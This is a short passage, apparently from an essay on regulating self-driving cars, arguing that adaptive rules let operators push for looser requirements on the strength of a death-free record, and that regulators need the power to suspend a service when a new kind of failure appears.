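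Adaptive rules also give the operator a reason to press for looser requirements at any review where its record looks good, and a record with no deaths can look good for a long time even when the cars are no safer than human drivers. Setting the conditions for relaxing a rule before the data arrive protects against this in the same way as defining failure before a test. But nobody can set conditions for a kind of failure that has not yet occurred, and those are the failures for which the regulator most needs the power to suspend a service before working out the failure rate.
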